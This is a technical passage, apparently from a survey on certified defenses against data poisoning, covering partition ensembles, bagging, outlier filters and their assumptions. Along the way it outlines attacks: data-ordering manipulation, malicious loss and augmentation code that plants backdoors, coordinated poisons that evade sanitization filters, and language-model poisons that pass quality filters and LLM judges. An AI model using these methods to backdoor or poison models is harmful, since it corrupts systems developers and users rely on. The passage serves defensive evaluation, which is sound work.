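A cheaper option is to use several encoders and divide the base classifiers among them. If k base classifiers share m encoders equally, a compromised encoder can switch at most k/m votes. A prediction therefore withstands c compromised encoders and r changes to the fine-tuning data as long as

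> 2 × (c × k/m + r) ≤ gap in votes

with one subtracted from the gap if the runner-up wins ties. In the running example, the gap is 19. With ten encoders and five base classifiers on each, the prediction withstands one bad encoder plus four changes to the fine-tuning data. With five encoders, one bad encoder could switch ten votes and flip the prediction. *SafeNet* applies the same principle to organizations that each train a model on their own data. Since each model has one vote, the ensemble can tolerate some completely corrupted models, and in certain cases about 30% of the training data can be poisoned.

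The formula is useful only if the encoders are independent. Two companies that scrape the same websites can pick up the same poisons, even if their network designs differ. An evaluator should check what data the encoders share before treating them as independent. Using several encoders also slows prediction. When 50 small classifiers share one frozen encoder, it processes each test image once, whereas with ten encoders, each one has to process the image.

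Using fully separate models can slow responses much more when they are language models. Ghitu and Wicker's 500 adapted models took 150 seconds to respond on a single GPU, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Freezing the first 13 layers and training only the last three made the ensemble about six times faster, but accuracy dropped from 67% to 54% and the median radius from 249 to 163. They note that running the models in parallel could cut the response time to 0.3 seconds but would require more hardware.

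The remaining option is to declare the encoder a trusted component. This does not reduce accuracy or speed, and it is often the only practical choice for a large pretrained model. The evaluator should identify the weights file by its cryptographic hash, name the supplier, and state what is known about the pretraining data. If that data came from the open web, even an honest supplier can train on poisoned examples without noticing, so trusting the supplier is not enough.

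Wang and colleagues justify trusting the encoder partly by arguing that targeted attacks on pretraining change the features of only a few inputs. This is a fair point about certified accuracy averaged over a large test set. It is less reassuring for someone who relies on a certificate for one important prediction, because the attacker chooses which inputs to target, and a backdoor can affect any image that contains the trigger.

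Tests can make it more reasonable to trust the encoder. The defense in *Secure Transfer Learning* reduced the success of the house-number backdoor from about 98% to about 4%, and accuracy rose from 68% to 92%. This evidence about known attacks can support the assumption that the encoder is sound, but it does not extend the certificate to the encoder.

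## Data order, random seeds, training code and hyperparameters

The DPA theorem assumes that training is a fixed function that turns an unordered set of labeled images into a classifier. Real training also depends on the order of the images, random numbers, the training code and settings such as the learning rate. An attacker who can influence any of these might change all 50 models in the running example without inserting, deleting or editing a single image, so the attack would have size zero under the certificate's measure.

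### Reordering the data

Neural networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent. The software divides the data into small batches and adjusts the weights after each one to reduce the error on that batch. One full pass through the data is called an epoch. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, approximate the weights at the end of an epoch as

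> θ_end ≈ θ₁ − η · Σⱼ ∇Lⱼ(θ₁) + η² · Σⱼ Σ_{k<j} ∇²Lⱼ(θ₁) ∇Lₖ(θ₁)

where θ₁ is the starting weights, η is the learning rate, and Lⱼ is the error on batch j. The first sum is the same in any order. The second pairs each batch with the batches that came before it, so it depends on the order. Developers normally shuffle the data at random, but an attacker can look for an order that pushes the weights in a harmful direction.

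In the attack, malicious code sits between the stored data and the model, for example in the operating system or the software that fetches batches. During the first epoch, it leaves the batches unchanged and trains a separate small model on them. After that, it ranks the images by the small model's error and delivers them in a harmful order, such as from easiest to hardest. It can reorder whole batches or regroup the individual images. The table gives the range of test accuracy over four such orders.

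| Dataset | No attack | Whole batches reordered | Individual items regrouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.5% | 78.2–79.7% | 26.1–31.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.6% | 51.5–54.0% | 18.0–31.4% |
| AG News (text) | 90.9% | 90.4–91.8% | 56.5–89.2% |

The image models in the last column were most accurate in the first epoch, before the attack began, and afterward were mostly close to chance. In one test, reordering the batches only in epoch 10 still left accuracy about 3 percentage points lower at epoch 100. A more limited attacker does less damage. *Let the Neurons Die* (2026) reordered only a short stretch at the start of training, which lowered accuracy modestly but did not stop the model from learning.

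Shumailov and colleagues also planted backdoors using only clean images. Their code computes how a batch of images with the trigger would change the weights, then searches random batches of ordinary images for one with a similar effect. With a trigger that spans the whole image, the backdoor worked up to 91% of the time on CIFAR-10 if the attacker could read the model's weights, and up to 68% if not. Altering the training images worked more than 99% of the time. With a trigger made of nine white lines, the backdoor worked at most 34% of the time without altered images. The clean-image attacks repeat some images and leave out others, so they change more than the data order.

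### What sorting and seeding protect

DPA defends against reordering. Levine and Feizi sort the images in each partition by their pixel values and labels, then set a random seed, the number that determines the software's sequence of random numbers. The same images then always form the same batches, so an attacker gains nothing by timing uploads, and the order in which a server lists its files has no effect. An inserted image shifts the images after it in the sorted list, but only in its own partition, and the theorem already assumes that the attacker controls that partition's vote.

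Sorting doesn't help if the malicious code runs after the sort. Code in the data loader could reorder the data for all 50 models, and the theorem would not cover this attack because the training function would have changed.

Exact copies can also change training without changing the set. A set cannot contain the same element twice, so uploading a second copy of an image with the same label doesn't change the set, but the software may train on both copies. If an attacker copied one image from each of ten partitions, ten models could change even though the distance between the original and altered sets is zero. The proof still works if the developer deletes exact repeats within each partition or the evaluator counts every copy as an insertion.

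The random seed can also let a change in one partition affect models trained on the others. Suppose a program sets the seed once and then trains the 50 models one after another. An extra image in the first partition can use up extra random numbers, for instance to choose how to crop it. All the later models then start from a different point in the random sequence, so one insertion could change all 50 models. Levine and Feizi avoid this by seeding each model's training with its partition number. Shuffling the whole dataset before splitting it causes the same problem, because a shuffle of 50,001 images generally puts them in a different order from a shuffle of 50,000.

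Using the same seed for every partition would be equally valid, but the models would tend to err on the same inputs. On MNIST with 3,000 partitions and trusted images, using different seeds raised the ensemble's accuracy from 91.60% to 93.90%, although the average model became slightly less accurate. The median radius fell from 663 label flips to 645. The seeds, like the hash function, do not need to be secret.

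Some certificates depend much more on data order. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) write a small model's entire training run as one optimization problem, which lets them calculate the worst possible attack exactly. They assume fixed starting weights and a fixed data order, with each poisoned example taking the place of the one it replaces. The result therefore holds for only one seed and does not cover insertions that shift later batches.

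### Why bagging needs unpredictable samples

Bagging's certificate relies on random sampling, so the attacker must not know in advance which images each model will train on. In the version of the running example with 1,000 models and 1,000 images per sample, the certified radius for one test image was 7. Jia and colleagues assume that the samples are uniformly random, so seven modified images would affect about 13% of them on average. An average image appears in about 20 samples, but by chance a few appear in about 40. An attacker who knew the samples in advance could modify seven of those images and affect about 24% of the samples. The winning class would then need a lead of 48 percentage points to be safe, but its lead is only 38.

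This could happen if a developer uses published code with its default seed on a dataset whose order the attacker can predict. An attacker who controls the sampling could do far more damage by putting one poisoned example in every sample. The developer should therefore draw the seed from a trustworthy source after data collection ends, and record it so that an evaluator can repeat the sampling.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, show how little protection bagging gives when the attacker knows which images each model was trained on. They trained 50 models on samples of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images each and computed certificates for those particular samples. Against an attacker who could make five changes, ordinary bagging certified none of the 10,000 test predictions, while assigning images by hash, which with these settings is the same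 as DPA, certified 7,268. With random sampling, about two dozen images would by chance be in six or more samples, and five well-chosen ones can reach over half the models.

### Repeatable training and rounding

DPA requires training to be repeatable, but it doesn't require training to be unpredictable. Jia and colleagues allow randomness in both sampling and training because their certificate concerns the probability of each vote. Chen and colleagues, who certify a fixed set of models, require both sampling and training to be repeatable.

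Setting a seed may not make training repeatable. Computers round the result of each calculation, so a total can depend on the order in which they add the numbers. In standard double precision, adding 0.3 to the sum of 0.1 and 0.2 gives 0.6000000000000001, but adding 0.1 to the sum of 0.2 and 0.3 gives 0.6. A graphics processor (GPU) may add thousands of numbers in an order that varies between runs, and training can amplify the differences until some votes change. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, note that results on GPUs depend on randomness in the hardware and operating system, which makes training code hard to test.

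The vote-counting argument still holds for any particular outcome of the training randomness, as long as the randomness in one model's training is unaffected by the other partitions' data. Nine poisons could not have changed the 31 to 12 prediction if all the rounding had been the same. But nobody can repeat the run to confirm this, and a new run on the same data might give 28 votes to 15, for a radius of 6. The developer should recompute the radius after every retraining, and use deterministic GPU operations if the software offers them.

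Rounding cannot directly affect DPA's radius, which is calculated only from vote counts, but it could affect the hash that assigns images to partitions. Ordinary pixel values are whole numbers, so their sum is exact. If the software first scales them to decimals between 0 and 1, two machines might get slightly different sums and put the same image in different partitions.

Rounding errors have broken certificates against altered test inputs, where the certified radius is usually not a whole number. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, searched just inside the computed radius for inputs that changed the prediction. They found inputs that were within the radius when measured with ordinary computer arithmetic, although in theory none should exist. The search succeeded for over 50% of random linear classifiers and for up to 15% of cases with a neural network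 on MNIST. Success rates were lower, but not zero, when they measured the changes with guaranteed bounds on the rounding error. Subtracting a small safety margin from the radius is not a reliable fix, since they still found such inputs within a radius reduced by 0.1. They recommend interval arithmetic, which tracks an upper and lower limit for every result.

Attackers can also tamper with the random numbers used in certification. Randomized smoothing certifies a test input by adding random noise to it many times and counting the model's predictions. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) altered one bit in every 64 of a random number generator's output. This misstated robustness by a factor of up to 81, and NIST's standard randomness tests did not detect the change.

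Nobody seems to have published a version of these two attacks against a poisoning certificate, so they are only analogies for poisoning. They are most relevant to RAB, which adds noise to training images and calculates its radius with the same formula as randomized smoothing. Bagging also depends on its random number generator, but its radius is a whole number, so a rounding error changes it only when the result is almost exactly on the boundary between two radii.

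### Compromised training code

Training code can insert a backdoor even if every stored image is clean. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov modified the code that calculates the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. For each batch, their code makes temporary copies of the images with a trigger and the attacker's label, and adds the loss on those copies to the normal loss. It balances the two losses automatically, so the attacker never needs to see the data or the finished model.

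They tested this on ImageNet with a pretrained model that was right 69.1% of the time. After fine-tuning with the malicious code, the model assigned the attacker's label to images with a particular nine-pixel pattern 99% of the time, and its ordinary accuracy was still 69.1%. A single-pixel trigger worked equally well and reduced accuracy to 68.9%. Another model rated film reviews that mentioned a certain name as positive 98% of the time.

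Attackers can also exploit data augmentation code, because it already alters images at random during training. Rance, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Augmentation Backdoors*, changed a routine so that it sometimes rotated an image by 45 degrees and replaced its label. The resulting CIFAR-10 model gave every rotated test image the attacker's label and classified 94.66% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 94.43% without the attack. A subtler variant keeps all the labels and manipulates only the random settings of a legitimate routine. Inspecting the dataset would not reveal either attack. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) points out that keeping the augmented images for review would mean saving a new copy of the dataset in every epoch.

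A partition ensemble doesn't protect against tampered training code, because all 50 models normally run the same code and could all learn the same backdoor, as they could from a backdoored encoder. Training the models with several independently written programs would limit the damage in principle, but most such programs rely on the same few libraries.

The evaluator therefore has to examine the code. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that the tests in three popular code repositories checked only the shape of the loss, not its value. A better test would compare the loss on a few known examples with a separately calculated value, but it could miss malicious code that activates only late in training. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also propose comparing the sequence of operations that computes the loss with an approved version during training.

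When training is repeatable, the evaluator can also retrain one partition with a separately obtained copy of the software and compare the weights. This comparison would reveal code that someone had altered on the developer's machine, but not a backdoor present in both copies.

### Hyperparameters tuned on poisoned data

Hyperparameters are settings a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate or the number of epochs. Developers often try several values and keep those that do best on a validation set, a group of images held back from training. If the validation images come from the same uploads as the training images, the choice of settings depends on data that an attacker may have poisoned.

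Suppose a developer compares two learning rates on 5,000 uploaded images. The model trained with the first rate classifies 3,508 correctly, and the model trained with the second classifies 3,507 correctly. An attacker then adds two images to this set that only the second model classifies as labeled, so the second rate now leads 3,509 to 3,508 and the developer uses it to train all 50 models. The test image that had 31 votes against 12 might have 20 against 22 under the second rate, in which case the attacker would have changed the prediction with two insertions instead of ten.

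Little evidence shows how well this would work against a certified ensemble. The attacker can choose only among the settings the developer tried, and two settings that nearly tie on validation data will probably agree on most test images. But a certificate has to hold for every image, including the few on which they disagree. The same reasoning applies to the number of partitions, the seed and the decision to stop training early, if the developer chooses them using pooled results.

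The simplest solution is to choose the training settings before collecting the data. Levine and Feizi took most of their settings for the basic version of DPA from earlier work, and turned off horizontal flips for handwritten digits because a mirrored digit is no longer the same digit. Published settings were presumably also tuned on some dataset, often the same benchmark used in the evaluation. This is harmless if the poisoning began after the tuning, but an evaluator should find out when the settings were tuned and on what data.

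The developer can instead tune each model inside its own partition. Tuning then counts as part of training under the theorem, and a poison can still change only one vote. But small validation sets give noisy results. If the developer in the running example held back 200 of each model's 1,000 images for validation, each model's measured accuracy would have a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish two similar settings.

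A third option is to train a separate ensemble with each candidate setting. If all the ensembles predict the same class for a test image, the smallest of their radii is valid whichever setting the developer picks. The list of candidates must not depend on the uploaded data, and ten candidates take ten times as much training as one.

### Checking each input to training

The table applies to a partition ensemble like the running example, except for the row on bagging.

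| Input to training | Does the proof cover it? | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Order in which data arrives | Yes, if the software sorts each partition and fixes the seed | Shuffle the raw files, retrain and compare the weights |
| Batches the model actually receives | Only if they follow from the sorted data and the seed | Log the batches for one partition and compare them with the expected sequence |
| Exact copies | Yes, if each copy counts as an insertion or the software removes repeats | Add a copy and see whether the count or the model changes |
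| Random seeds | Yes, if they do not depend on the data and each partition has its own random sequence | Add one image and confirm that the other 49 models stay the same |
| Bagging's random samples | Only if the attacker cannot predict or control them | Confirm that the developer drew the seed after data collection closed, and repeat the sampling |
| Hardware and software versions | The proof assumes repeatable training | Train twice on the same data and compare the weights |
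| Rounding in the hash | Yes, if every machine gets the same result | Recompute the partitions on a different machine |
| Loss, augmentation and other code | No, the proof takes the code as given | Review the code, test loss values and retrain one partition with a separate copy |
| Hyperparameters | Yes, if the developer fixed them beforehand or tuned them inside each partition | Trace each setting to the data and date behind the choice |

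## Error bounds for defenses that filter outliers

A developer can also try to remove poisons before training, instead of limiting how far each one's influence can spread. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) derived a certificate for developers who do this with an outlier filter. The certificate limits only the model's average error, but it can cover attacks far larger than the running example's radius of 9. On one easy dataset, it covers an attacker who adds poisons equal to 30% of the clean data.

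The bound holds even if the attacker knows the filter, the training method and all the clean data. It assumes the attacker can add points but cannot change or delete existing ones.

### Sphere and slab filters

Steinhardt and colleagues study two filters for tasks with two classes. Both start from the center of each class, which is the average of all its points. The sphere filter discards any point that is too far from the center of its own class. The slab filter draws a line through the two centers, measures how far along that line a point is from its own center, and discards the point if the distance is too large. In symbols:

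> sphere: keep (x, y) if ‖x − μ_y‖ ≤ r_y
>
> slab: keep (x, y) if |⟨x − μ_y, μ_y − μ_−y⟩| ≤ s_y

Here x is the point's features, y is its label (+1 or −1), μ_y is the center of its class and μ_−y is the center of the other class. The angle brackets stand for the inner product, and the developer chooses the thresholds r_y and s_y.

The sphere filter treats all directions alike. An image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, and clean images differ from the average in many ways unrelated to which digit they show, so the sphere has to be wide to keep them. An attacker could use that room to move a poisoned image toward the other class. The slab filter limits movement in that direction.

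### Deriving the bound

The bound applies to classifiers such as the linear support vector machine (SVM), which gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted features and predicts a class from the sign of the total. Training looks for the weights θ with the lowest hinge loss:

> ℓ(θ; x, y) = max(0, 1 − y⟨θ, x⟩)

The loss is zero for points the model classifies correctly by a comfortable margin, and at least 1 for points it gets wrong. So an average loss of 0.07 means the model misclassifies at most 7% of the points.

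Suppose there are n clean points and the attacker adds εn poisons that all pass the filter. Losses are never negative, so the trained model's loss on the clean data is at most its loss on the clean data and poisons together. Training chose the model with the lowest combined loss, so that loss is no higher than the combined loss of any other model θ. If θ is fixed, the attacker can do no worse to it than to put every poison at the single passing point where its loss is highest. The trained model's average loss on the clean data is therefore at most

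> U(θ) = (average loss of θ on the clean data) + ε × (highest loss of θ on any point that passes the filter)

This holds for every θ, so the developer can search for the θ with the smallest U. Such a bound is called minimax because it minimizes a maximum.

The search also produces an attack. At each step, the algorithm finds the point with the highest loss under the current model among those that pass the filter, then adjusts the model to fit that point better. The points found over εn steps are the poisons. Steinhardt and colleagues prove that for convex losses, the training loss under this attack approaches the bound as the dataset grows. If the attack's loss is close to the bound, no other attack can raise the training loss much further, which an evaluator could not learn from attacks alone.

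"Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks" first tests a defense that combines both filters and uses the true class centers. The task was to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, with 13,007 training images from MNIST. With ε = 0.3, or about 3,900 poisoned examples, the certified limit on error was 7%, and none of the attacks tried raised the error above 4%. On Dogfish, a set of 1,800 dog and fish photos, the certified limit was 10%.

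The digits are safe because a poisoned point that passes the filter can do little damage. If U is 0.07 and ε is 0.3, the worst passing point has a loss of at most 0.07/0.3, or about 0.23. Because this is below 1, some model fits the clean data well and also agrees with the label of every point that could pass the filter.

Text gives the attacker much more freedom. In a set of 25,000 IMDB film reviews, each review has 89,527 features, one for each distinct word. Most of these words have little to do with whether a review is positive, so they widen the range of points that pass the filter without moving the two classes further apart. Adding 3% poison raised the test error from 12% to 23%, even though the filter used the true class centers.

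### Assumptions behind the bound

The derivation bounds the loss on clean training data, but a developer cares about the loss on new data. Steinhardt and colleagues assume the two losses are close, which is reasonable if the dataset is large and training keeps the weights small. This assumption is less certain for Dogfish, which has 2,048 features and only 1,800 training images, so a model could fit the training data well and still do badly on new photos.

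The derivation also assumes that the filter does little harm to the clean data. It lets the model train on all of that data, whereas a real filter discards some. The illustrations set thresholds at the 70th percentile of the clean data, so each filter removes about 30% of the clean points. An evaluator can check this assumption by training on clean data with and without the filter and comparing accuracy.

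The third requirement is a convex loss, which has no local minimum worse than the best solution. The derivation assumes that training finds the model with the lowest combined loss. Training a neural network does not guarantee this, and an attacker might be able to steer it toward a bad solution. The bound would then be invalid, though the search might still produce useful attacks.

In practice, this restricts the bound to linear models and similar classifiers. These classifiers can use features from a neural network, as the Dogfish classifier does with Inception-v3, but the bound then takes the network as given, as DPA does with a shared encoder.

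Unlike DPA's radius, the bound requires clean data to compute, because the first term of U is the loss on unpoisoned data. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore recommend it for comparing designs on known datasets, and do not present it as a guarantee for a deployed system.

The machine-learning conference NIPS accepted the paper in 2017 and published the reviews. One reviewer considered the method useful for discovering that a classifier is sensitive to poisoning, but warned against concluding that a classifier is robust if the method finds no sensitivity. That warning is fair for a new dataset on which nobody has checked the method's assumptions, but it seems too strict where they hold, because a low error bound then covers even attacks that nobody has tried.

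### How poisons move the filter

The 7% certificate for the digits used a fixed filter, meaning that the poisons had no effect on what it kept. This filter used the true class centers, which no developer knows exactly. A more practical fixed filter might accept only documents whose words are all on an approved list, or use centers computed from a small trusted dataset. Most real filters are data-dependent, because they estimate the centers from the same data they are supposed to clean.

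Steinhardt and colleagues estimated the filters' centers from the poisoned data and left the filters otherwise unchanged. An attack with 30% poison then raised the error from 1% to 40% on the digits and from 1% to 22% on Dogfish.

Suppose two classes in two dimensions, A and B, have 500 clean points each, with centers at (0, 0) and (4, 0). The slab filter keeps points within 1 unit of their class center, measured along the line between the centers, and the sphere filter keeps points within 5 units of their class center in any direction. An attacker wants to put 300 points labeled A at (4, 5), which is as far along that line as the center of B. A fixed filter would discard them all, since they are 4 units from the center of A along the line and 6.4 units from it overall.

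If the filter estimates the centers, the 300 poisons among the 800 points labeled A pull A's estimated center to (1.5, 1.9). The line from there to B's center slopes downward, so the slab rotates with it. The poisons are only about 0.1 units from their estimated center along this line and 4 units from it in total. They therefore fall inside both the slab and the sphere, and the filter keeps all 300.

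With only 50 poisons, or 5%, the same plan fails because the estimated center hardly moves and the poisons are still 3 units away along the line. Placing them farther to the side would rotate the slab more but would take them outside the sphere.

For the digits, Steinhardt and colleagues similarly calculated that the training loss with the estimated filter would be no more than 0.12 with at most 5% poison, which would limit the error to about 12%. They consider the dataset safe with that much poison. This calculation is less rigorous than the one for fixed filters because it relies on random sampling to find the worst way to divide the poison between the classes.

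### Poisons that vouch for one another

Defenses that filter outliers can also fail when attackers control far less than 30% of the data, which matters because even 5% is a lot for an outsider to control. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) did serious damage with 3%. They designed attacks to pass five filters, each of which estimated its parameters from the poisoned data and discarded 5% of each class.

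| Filter | What it discards | How the poisons pass | Covered by the 2017 bound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 (the sphere filter) | Points far from their class center | The attacker searches only among points close enough to the center | Yes |
| Slab | Points far from their center along the line between the centers | The attacker searches only inside the slab | Yes |
| Loss | Points that a model trained on all the data fits badly | Many similar poisons make the model fit them | No |
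| SVD | Points that do not follow the main patterns of variation in the data | Many similar poisons become one of the main patterns | No |
| k-NN | Points far from their fifth-nearest neighbor | The poisons are one another's neighbors | No |

Test error rose from 3% to 24% on Enron, a collection of spam and ordinary email, and from 12% to 29% on the film reviews. For Enron, 3% poison means adding about 124 emails to 4,137. The attackers did not need to know which of the five filters the defender would use.

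Only two of the five filters, L2 and slab, had a certificate, and these attacks did not break it. On the two text datasets, that 2017 bound was already too high to guarantee much. On the handwritten digits, where the bound was low, one of the new attacks had no appreciable effect with 3% poison.

The loss, SVD and k-NN filters fail because they compare each point with the rest of the data, which includes the other poisons. An email that resembles no other stands out, but a few dozen nearly identical ones do not, since each has close neighbors. Such filters suit accidental errors, which are usually unrelated to one another, but an attacker can coordinate the poisons. Koh and colleagues found that neither the k-NN filter nor the SVD filter reduced the damage their attacks did.

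Grouping the poisons does not weaken an attack on a linear classifier. With the hinge loss, each poison with a margin below 1 contributes a gradient proportional to its features. Sixty such poisons with the same label therefore contribute the same total gradient as 60 copies of their average. If the points that pass the filter form a convex set, which contains the average of any points in it, the average passes too. The same is true of poisons with the other label, so two distinct points are enough to reproduce any attack.

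Koh and colleagues prove this for two-class SVMs and logistic regression, assuming that the filter is fixed and that points can be copied a fractional number of times. With ten classes, an SVM attack needs up to 90 distinct points. If a developer deletes exact repeats, the attacker can avoid this by adding a little noise to each copy.

The attack needed an extra step to get past the loss filter, because a poison that contradicts the model usually has a high loss. The attackers first chose a bad model that still fits most of the clean data, then looked for poisons that this model fits well. Once training has moved toward the bad model, the poisons look ordinary, and the clean points they contradict have higher losses. An attack without this step raised the error on Enron to only 10% against the loss filter.

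An attacker who controls 3% of the data can add 21 percentage points of error because the hinge loss has no upper limit, so a few poisoned points with very high losses can outweigh many clean ones. If a developer could train a model to minimize the number of mistakes directly, an attacker with a share ε of the data could add at most ε/(1 − ε) to the error on the training set, or about 3 percentage points here. But finding such a model is computationally hard in general.

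### Why grouping does not help against DPA

A partition ensemble does not filter points by how unusual they look, so similar poisons cannot get past it by making one another look normal. The DPA proof allows for the worst arrangement of poisons, so the radius covers nine poisoned photos whether they are near-copies of one photo or unrelated.

The 2017 bound for fixed filters also covers coordinated poisons. It assumes that every poison is at the most harmful point that passes the filter, and because a fixed filter judges each point separately, many poisons pass no more easily than one. An evaluator who reads that coordinated poisons defeat sanitization should therefore check whether the defense compares training points with one another. If it does, an attacker can exploit the comparison, unless a proof covers coordinated poisons.

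The bound limits how many test images are misclassified, but not which ones. An error of 7% on the 2,163 test images in the digit task is about 151 mistakes, so an attacker could change the prediction on one chosen image while the total error stays far below the bound. DPA does protect the prediction on that image, but only against a small number of changes to the training data.

### Refitting the filter inside the attack

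To test a data-dependent filter, an evaluator has to let the poisons influence it. Many attacks fit the filter once on clean data and then search for poisons that pass. The following procedure updates the filter as the attack develops:

1. Fit the filter on the clean data.
2. Search for the most damaging poisons that pass it.
3. Refit the filter on the clean data and these poisons together.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the poisons stop changing.
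5. Run the whole defense on the combined data, including its own fitting of the filter, and measure the test error.

Koh and colleagues tried this on the handwritten digits with 30% poison. Their attack raised the error by 1.1 percentage points without refitting during the search and by 7.5 points with it. An evaluator who skipped the refitting would have reported that the filter works very well.

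However, refitting is not enough by itself. The specialized attack from 2017 raised the error on the same task by 39 points, about five times as much. Koh and colleagues suggest that their search may have used poor settings or starting points, or that it may be weak when there are many poisons. An attack that fails against a filter is therefore poor evidence that the filter is safe. Where a bound is available, the evaluator should compare the attack with it, because a large gap means that either the bound is loose or a better attack exists.

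The effect of refitting depends on the number of poisons. On Enron with 3% poison, refitting added only a few percentage points, because 124 emails barely move the class centers. Koh and colleagues left it out of most of their experiments for that reason. An evaluator with limited computing time might also skip it for a small attack, but should first check how far the poisons move the filter's parameters.

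The choice of attack made a larger difference on Enron. A standard gradient attack, which adjusts each poisoned point separately, never raised the error above 10%. An improved version, which groups the poisoned points and handles whole-number word counts better, raised it above 20%. One attack reached 17% error in 27 seconds, while another took 286 minutes, so an evaluator who stopped the slower one after an hour would have underestimated how much error it could cause.

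Evaluators should also design the attack for the defender's actual training method. When Koh and colleagues designed poisons for one loss function and the defender trained with another, the poisons still worked against most filters, but the loss filter caught many more of them. This mismatch makes the loss filter look stronger than it would be against an attacker who knows the system.

On Enron, stronger regularization generally made attacks against the L2 filter more damaging, even though it limits the influence of individual points by keeping the model's weights small. A more constrained model has trouble fitting both the poisoned and the clean data, so it makes more mistakes on the clean data.

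These tests leave out an attacker who tries to make the filter discard valuable clean data. The 2018 attacks assume that the filter keeps every clean point, which favors the defender. An evaluator can check for this damage by comparing which clean points the filter removes with and without the poisons.

### Filters for neural networks and language models

Better outlier detectors may not solve the problem. Koh and colleagues note that for many kinds of data, even a perfect model of normal points cannot stop an attacker from shifting the data's average, because each poisoned point can be plausible by itself while all of them shift the average in the same direction. Koh and colleagues thought methods from robust statistics were more promising, and named one such training algorithm, Sever, that nobody had yet tried to break.

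Later work on neural networks looked for other signs of poisoning. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, studied attacks that make small changes to existing images so that the model misclassifies one chosen target. When a network was trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, only 8% of the poisons made the attack succeed. These poisons did not have the highest loss, so a loss filter would mostly have removed clean images. But early in training, they began to change the model's weights in ways unlike any other example. The proposed defense repeatedly drops examples that stand out in this way.

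This works because the attacker in that setting can change each image only slightly, and every poison starts from a different image. An attacker who can insert new images could add near-copies of one effective poison. These would affect the weights in almost the same way, so they might no longer be isolated. Yang and colleagues prove that training after filtering resembles training on the full data, which helps with accuracy but does not limit what an attacker can achieve.

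No published bound like the one from 2017 seems to cover the filters that developers use on language-model data. The evidence for these filters comes from tests, and the results depend mostly on whether the attacker tried to make the poisons look ordinary. The poisons in *Winter Soldier* (2025) were not designed to look ordinary, and a standard quality classifier rated all of them as low quality. *Phantom Transfer* found that a word-frequency filter and a language-model judge each removed every example of a known backdoor attack that used a strange trigger word.

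The same kinds of filter flagged at most about 6% of the examples in *Phantom Transfer*'s own attack, even when the judge had a full description of it. They flagged clean data at a similar rate, so they did little better than chance. Four filters that look for unusual points or clusters in a numerical representation of the text also failed to stop the attack. However, the main experiments were a hard test for outlier filters because every example in the dataset was poisoned, leaving no clean majority to compare with. The attack also weakens as the share of poison falls.

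Filters have also done badly with far fewer poisons. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisons with 5,040 clean examples of mathematical problem solving, then tested three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge. Most configurations detected none of the poisons, which resembled ordinary examples on the same subject.

Filtering by loss has not improved much since 2018 either. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) trained a language model on 10,000 examples, 1% of them poisoned to make the model refuse certain requests. Discarding the half of the data with the highest loss removed 48% of the poisons, about as many as discarding half at random would have. A refusal is easier to learn than a full answer, so the poisons did not have unusually high losses.

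Developers who collect pretraining data from the web mostly use quality filters, which aren't designed to detect poisons. Zhang and colleagues ran three published sets of poisons through four public filtering pipelines. The poisoned documents passed the filters at rates within 6.4 percentage points of the clean versions of the same documents. One set contained film reviews with a rare trigger word. A filter for improbable text caught a few of these reviews, but the pipelines do not include that filter.

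Many of the rules in these pipelines are fixed, so poisons cannot shift them as they shift an estimated class center, but an attacker can write text that satisfies them. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the output of a website that feeds generated nonsense to crawlers. The filters used for FineWeb passed 16.4% of the pages when paragraphs lacked final punctuation and 91.9% when they had it. Zhang and colleagues also collected code from Poison Fountain, and about two-thirds of the samples they checked by hand contained errors such as broken logic. A public code filter passed 93.6% of the Poison Fountain code and 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub.

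They did not train a model on this material, so its effect on a model is unknown. Passing rates matter less than they seem to, because the second term of the 2017 bound depends on the most harmful point the filter would accept, even if the filter rejects almost everything else. An evaluator can calculate how harmful that point is for a digit classifier, but for a language model can only search for bad examples that pass, without knowing whether a worse one exists.

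## Which predictions are certified, and what an attacker can do with the rest

A filter's error bound applies to a whole test set, whereas a certified radius applies to one prediction, and radii within the same system differ widely. Suppose an attacker can make nine insertions or deletions in the training set of the 50-model ensemble. The ensemble classifies about half of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly with a radius of at least 9, so the attacker cannot change those predictions. It misclassifies about 30% even without an attack. The remaining 20% or so are classified correctly but with a radius below 9, so the attacker can try to change them.

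*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* reruns DPA with 50 partitions and shows how the unprotected share grows as the attack gets larger. The last column is the accuracy without an attack minus the certified share.

| Insertions or deletions | Correct and certified | Correct but unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.15% | 0% |
| 1 | 67.85% | 2.30% |
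| 3 | 63.15% | 7.00% |
| 5 | 58.07% | 12.08% |
| 10 | 46.44% | 23.71% |
| 15 | 33.46% | 36.69% |
| 20 | 19.36% | 50.79% |

For about 230 of the 10,000 test images, a single poison might be enough to turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

### Averages and chosen targets

A certified accuracy of 50% means that a randomly chosen image has a 50% chance of being both correctly classified and protected, but attackers can choose their targets. If an attacker needs to change the prediction for only one of ten images, and each has an independent 20% chance of being correctly classified but unprotected, there is an 89% chance that at least one is open to attack.

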